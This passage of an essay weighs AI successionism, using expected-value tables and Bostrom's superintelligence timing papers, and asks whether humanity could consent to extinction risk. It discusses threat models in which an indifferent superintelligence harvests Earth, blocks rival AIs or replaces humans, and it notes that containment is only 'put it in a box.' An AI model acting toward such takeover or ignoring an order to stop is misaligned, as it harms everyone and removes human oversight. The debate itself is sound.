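Another answer, from economics, appears in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, where a contributor points out that people, firms and countries often have different aims but mostly trade rather than fight, because war is riskier and more wasteful. But war is wasteful chiefly when the other side can hit back, and the incentive to trade depends on how much there is to gain. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them,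 and most were not replaced when they died.

The best reply to Torres is that our being useless would matter to a superintelligence only if it wanted us for our usefulness. A family will keep an old dog that does no work because they love it. Whether a superintelligence would keep us likewise depends on what it values. If high intelligence can go with almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, it can go with caring about humans, so superiority alone gives an AI no reason to remove us.

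A superintelligence would have to care about us, not merely bear us no ill will. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because the sun has more energy, since it could harvest both. It would also have a motive to stop us from building a rival. Musk hoped in 2023 that a smarter AI would keep humans because it found us interesting (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, 2023). Mowshowitz objects to a later version of this idea that we would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make out of the same matter, not just more interesting than rocks. He adds that people whom an AI had redesigned to be fascinating might not have a good time.

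Even a benevolent superintelligence could make people unhappy. *Varieties of doom* warns that people living beside one that had mastered every skill might wallow in their inferiority, perhaps alone, because everyone else would prefer its company. However, people already live contentedly with neighbours who are better than them at most things.

A harder problem for Druggan is that the AI might care about value in general rather than about us. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "too sad in some ways" to keep around. A superintelligence that wanted the most valuable universe possible might work out how many happier minds it could run on the energy humanity uses and, reasoning much as Druggan does, decide that humanity could be replaced. Humans would be safe beside it only if it kept protecting them even when it could replace them with something better, which is what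 the parent on X wanted for the child.

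## Whether that value would justify risking human extinction

Nobody can promise that a superintelligence would protect people in this way, so building one is a gamble. Druggan called it "a risk worth taking", but he gave no odds and did not say what alternative he was comparing it with. Even if taking the risk would be better than never building superintelligence, it might not be worth taking this year.

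### Never, now or later

The standard way to assess a gamble is by its expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. A one in ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. Nobody has the numbers needed to apply this to superintelligence, so the ones below are invented, with values meant to be acceptable to Druggan.

Suppose a human future without superintelligence is worth 1, coexistence with superintelligence is worth 10, and replacement by valuable AI is worth 9, since Druggan prefers coexistence but considers replacement acceptable. An outcome in which humans are gone and nothing of value has replaced them is worth 0.

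| Outcome | Value | Chance when building now | Chance after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| Replacement by valuable AI | 9 | 20% | 20% |
| Worthless outcome | 0 | 50% | 20% |

Building now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 0, or 4.8, while never building has a value of 1. On these values, building now is better than never building, even though it carries a 70% chance that humanity ends. But waiting for the better odds has an expected value of 7.8, or about 7.6 after subtracting 2% for the delay. Someone who shares all of Druggan's values therefore has a reason to wait.

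Waiting is still better than building now if superintelligence is more valuable. If the two good outcomes are worth a hundred times as much, building now is worth 480, waiting is worth about 764, and never building is still worth 1. The "great value" Druggan speaks of is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but not for hurrying.

Someone who thinks that only humans matter could also reject a permanent ban, since building now would still be worth 3 if replacement were worth 0. But the case against a ban depends on the bad outcomes being no worse than nothing. If there were a 10% chance of a future full of suffering AIs, worth −40, building now would be worth 0.8, and never building would be better.

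Several things could reverse the case for waiting. If waiting didn't change the odds, it would lose 2% and gain nothing. If a careful developer waited while a careless one went ahead, the odds might get worse. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, but with these numbers, building now would be the better bet only if the chance of that exceeded about 43%.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

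Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, should put preventing extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. Every second that the energy of the reachable galaxies goes unused wastes the chance to support an enormous number of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

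Druggan would assess the risk differently because he wouldn't regard replacement by valuable AI as a catastrophe. He would still have reason to spend a long time reducing the chance of a worthless outcome, and that reason gets stronger the more value he expects from a future run by superintelligence.

This patience has a limit, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background danger against the danger of deployment. It finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The second finding is a little at odds with Druggan's use of the word "selfish" about a parent who wanted less risk.

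*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how well the medicine works. If people could expect 60 more years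 instead of 1,400, it would fall to about 33%.

The 2026 paper allows far more risk than the 2003 one, mainly because people now alive can't wait ten million years. If they die before the launch, they get none of the benefit, however safe the launch has become.

But the 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answer depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it improves people's chance of surviving the launch by more than it raises their chance of dying from ordinary causes first. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research cuts it by 10% of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, by which time the risk is down to about 19%. If research cuts it by 90% a year, the best wait is less than two years. If research cuts it by only 1%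 a year, launching immediately is best, because people would die faster than the launch became safer.

The simple model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but too many early deaths. At Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year. Far fewer people would therefore die before the launch during a short delay than the model implies, and waiting a little longer would make sense even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

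Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and Bostrom finds that allowing for this caution lengthens the recommended delays, though not dramatically. He adds that a treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could lengthen them much more, since people would then lose less by waiting.

He also thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until someone can build a superintelligence, then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. This assumes that people can keep the system contained while they study it. Damon Sasi, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #156 Part 2*), called that assumption the paper's glaring flaw and said its safety argument is basically "just put it in a box."

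Bostrom is wary of earlier pauses and of badly designed ones. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly afterwards. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously powerful state. These are serious worries about how to pause, and they could cancel the benefit, but they apply to some pauses much more than others. A company that uses its lead over competitors to run extra tests needs no worldwide enforcement, and its pause ends when the competitors catch up. Bostrom notes that such leads are currently a few months long.

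Many readers disliked the paper. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Oliver Habryka, also quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another critic pointed out that if future people are given no weight, worldwide infertility would be acceptable in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone now alive.

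The infertility example seems decisive against relying on the person-affecting view alone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the view was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible one. That is reasonable, because an ethics should also give some weight to the sick and old people who will die during a delay.

The paper gives Druggan's argument little support. It sets aside digital minds with moral status, so it assigns no value to a galaxy of happy AIs without humans. It argues for accepting risk to save human lives, whereas Druggan appeals to the value of the superintelligence itself. He could combine the two arguments, but he would then also have to count the vast future that led Bostrom to recommend patience in 2003.

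### Eight billion deaths

In all these calculations, a large enough gain can outweigh a death. The table values coexistence at 10 and replacement at 9, so the death of everyone on Earth lowers the value of the best outcome by only a tenth. Someone who finds this absurd could give replacement a lower value, but there is also a case for not making such calculations at all.

Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people die out, from being extinct, the state of there being no people left. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it killed people or made them suffer. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so humanity could end without anything bad happening if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, being extinct would also be bad, because humanity would lose the happiness, friendship,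 art and science it would otherwise have had. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

Druggan is not a pro-extinctionist in this sense, since he denied that extinction was an upside. His torch metaphor is best read as an answer to the further-loss views. If a successor goes on doing science and enjoying life, much of what people who hold those views want to preserve would survive. But that would not lessen the harm of going extinct to the people alive at the time. If an AI kills a thirty-year-old woman, she loses the next fifty years of her life even if the AI goes on to write great symphonies.

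The derivation of the 97% figure shows how little a total can reveal about such losses. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The launch would be a success by that measure, despite killing nearly eight billion people. Bostrom's later models would rate this launch lower, because they allow for extra years being worth less to people who already have many. But a larger benefit to the survivors could make up for that, and it is hard to believe that any benefit to the three would make it acceptable to kill the 97.

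The problem is worse when those who would gain don't exist yet. Suppose a hospital could painlessly kill one patient and use the savings to give ten infertile couples a healthy baby each. The ten new lives might contain far more happiness than the rest of the patient's life, but killing the patient would still be murder. If the hospital refuses, the babies are never conceived, so they never exist to regret it. Likewise, a superintelligence that is never built does not suffer or miss the future it would have had.

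A successionist can reply that the interests of possible beings do seem to count sometimes. If a couple knew that any child they had would live in constant agony, that would be a strong reason not to have one, even though the child doesn't exist yet. It would be odd if only the misery of possible beings counted and never their happiness. Philosophers have not agreed on how to resolve this. But even someone who thinks the happiness of future beings is a reason to create them can deny that their lives count as much as those of existing people, or that they could justify killing anyone.

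The successionist's better reply is that taking a risk is different from killing, and nobody in this debate is proposing to kill anyone. Engineers accept that their bridges might collapse, and we don't call them murderers for building them. But we excuse them because we assume they have made a collapse very unlikely and would be horrified by one. Someone who goes ahead despite a 70% chance that everybody dies, and says beforehand that this would be ok, has a much weaker excuse.

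### Who agreed to the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A man with severe heart disease may accept a dangerous operation because the heart is his, but a surgeon who performed it on everyone in the building without their consent, because on average they would live longer, would be committing a crime. Bostrom also says that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and the healthy do, so no single answer suits everyone.

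The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has made similar complaints for years. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023, he said the views of Larry Page and Richard Sutton gave him "the creeps", and that building machines that are superior to us and pursue their own goals rather than ours is "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought that working towards AI that could overpower us and was designed to be self-interested should be a crime, as human cloning is.

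Bengio was less critical of the AI companies. He thought many of their staff were betting that they could make powerful machines safe and share the benefits, a bet he said might be reasonable if they took enough care. His complaint therefore applies more directly to Druggan, who would accept a successor that replaced us, than to a typical AI developer.

Bengio's more recent remarks are about everyone in the race. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026), he told an audience in Berlin on November 6 that "we are all guinea pigs" in an experiment run by about a dozen people. He pointed out that aircraft and drug makers must prove to independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves.

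Every large technology imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it, which is the obvious answer to an objection based on consent. Cars kill pedestrians, including some who would have opposed allowing cars, and factory smoke reaches people who don't buy the factory's products. If new technology needed everyone's consent, a single objector could have stopped electricity.

This shows that unanimous consent is too much to ask for, but some form of consent may still be needed. People usually accept a risk without individual consent only when other conditions are met: the risk is small or the people exposed to it share the benefits, someone outside the company has checked it, and survivors can sue, change the law or ban the product if things go wrong. Extinction would leave no survivors to do any of this, and if AI replaced us, the benefits would go to the AI. The risk would also be far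 above what people seem willing to accept. Mowshowitz mentions that when people stated the highest risk of extinction they would tolerate in exchange for the benefits, a majority gave a figure below 1%.

Delay also puts some people at risk without their consent. A woman with terminal cancer may want superintelligence as soon as possible, because nothing else is likely to save her. If a government imposes a ten-year pause, it decides for her, and she dies. Her case is the strongest reply to the consent objection, because unlike the minds nobody has created, she exists and stands to lose something. But she has no right to a cure regardless of the risk to others. We wouldn't let her doctors test a drug on her neighbours without asking them, even if the test were her only hope. She can still fairly demand that governments use a pause to make superintelligence safer or look for other cures.

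Even a good outcome could take something important from people without their consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes people in San Francisco who hope that humanity will survive and entrust its future to a benevolent AI. Teslo objects that humans would live comfortably but no longer choose their civilisation's direction, and finds it hard to see what democracy would then mean or what role most people's consent would play.

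If Teslo is right, coexistence may be worth less than 10. Someone who cares deeply about self-government might value this kind of coexistence at 3 and replacement at 0. Building now would then be worth 0.9, slightly less than never building, while waiting for the better odds would still be worth about 1.8. So even someone who has no sympathy for successionism and dislikes the comfortable outcome could want superintelligence eventually, if waiting made it much safer.

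A vote could answer part of Teslo's objection. If most people, well informed and free to refuse, chose to let an AI govern them, they would be exercising self-determination rather than losing it. But their grandchildren might want to reverse the decision, and could do so only if the AI still obeyed an order to stop.

Successionists can say that refusing to build superintelligence decides for others too. If humanity never builds it, trillions of minds that might have loved being alive will never exist, and they will have had no say. But the refusal overrides no one's wishes, because minds that never exist have none. A couple who decide not to have children don't need the children's permission. The successionist argument also works only against a permanent ban. If people wait thirty years and then build a superintelligence, there can still be trillions of such minds, and they would have little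 reason to complain about the delay.
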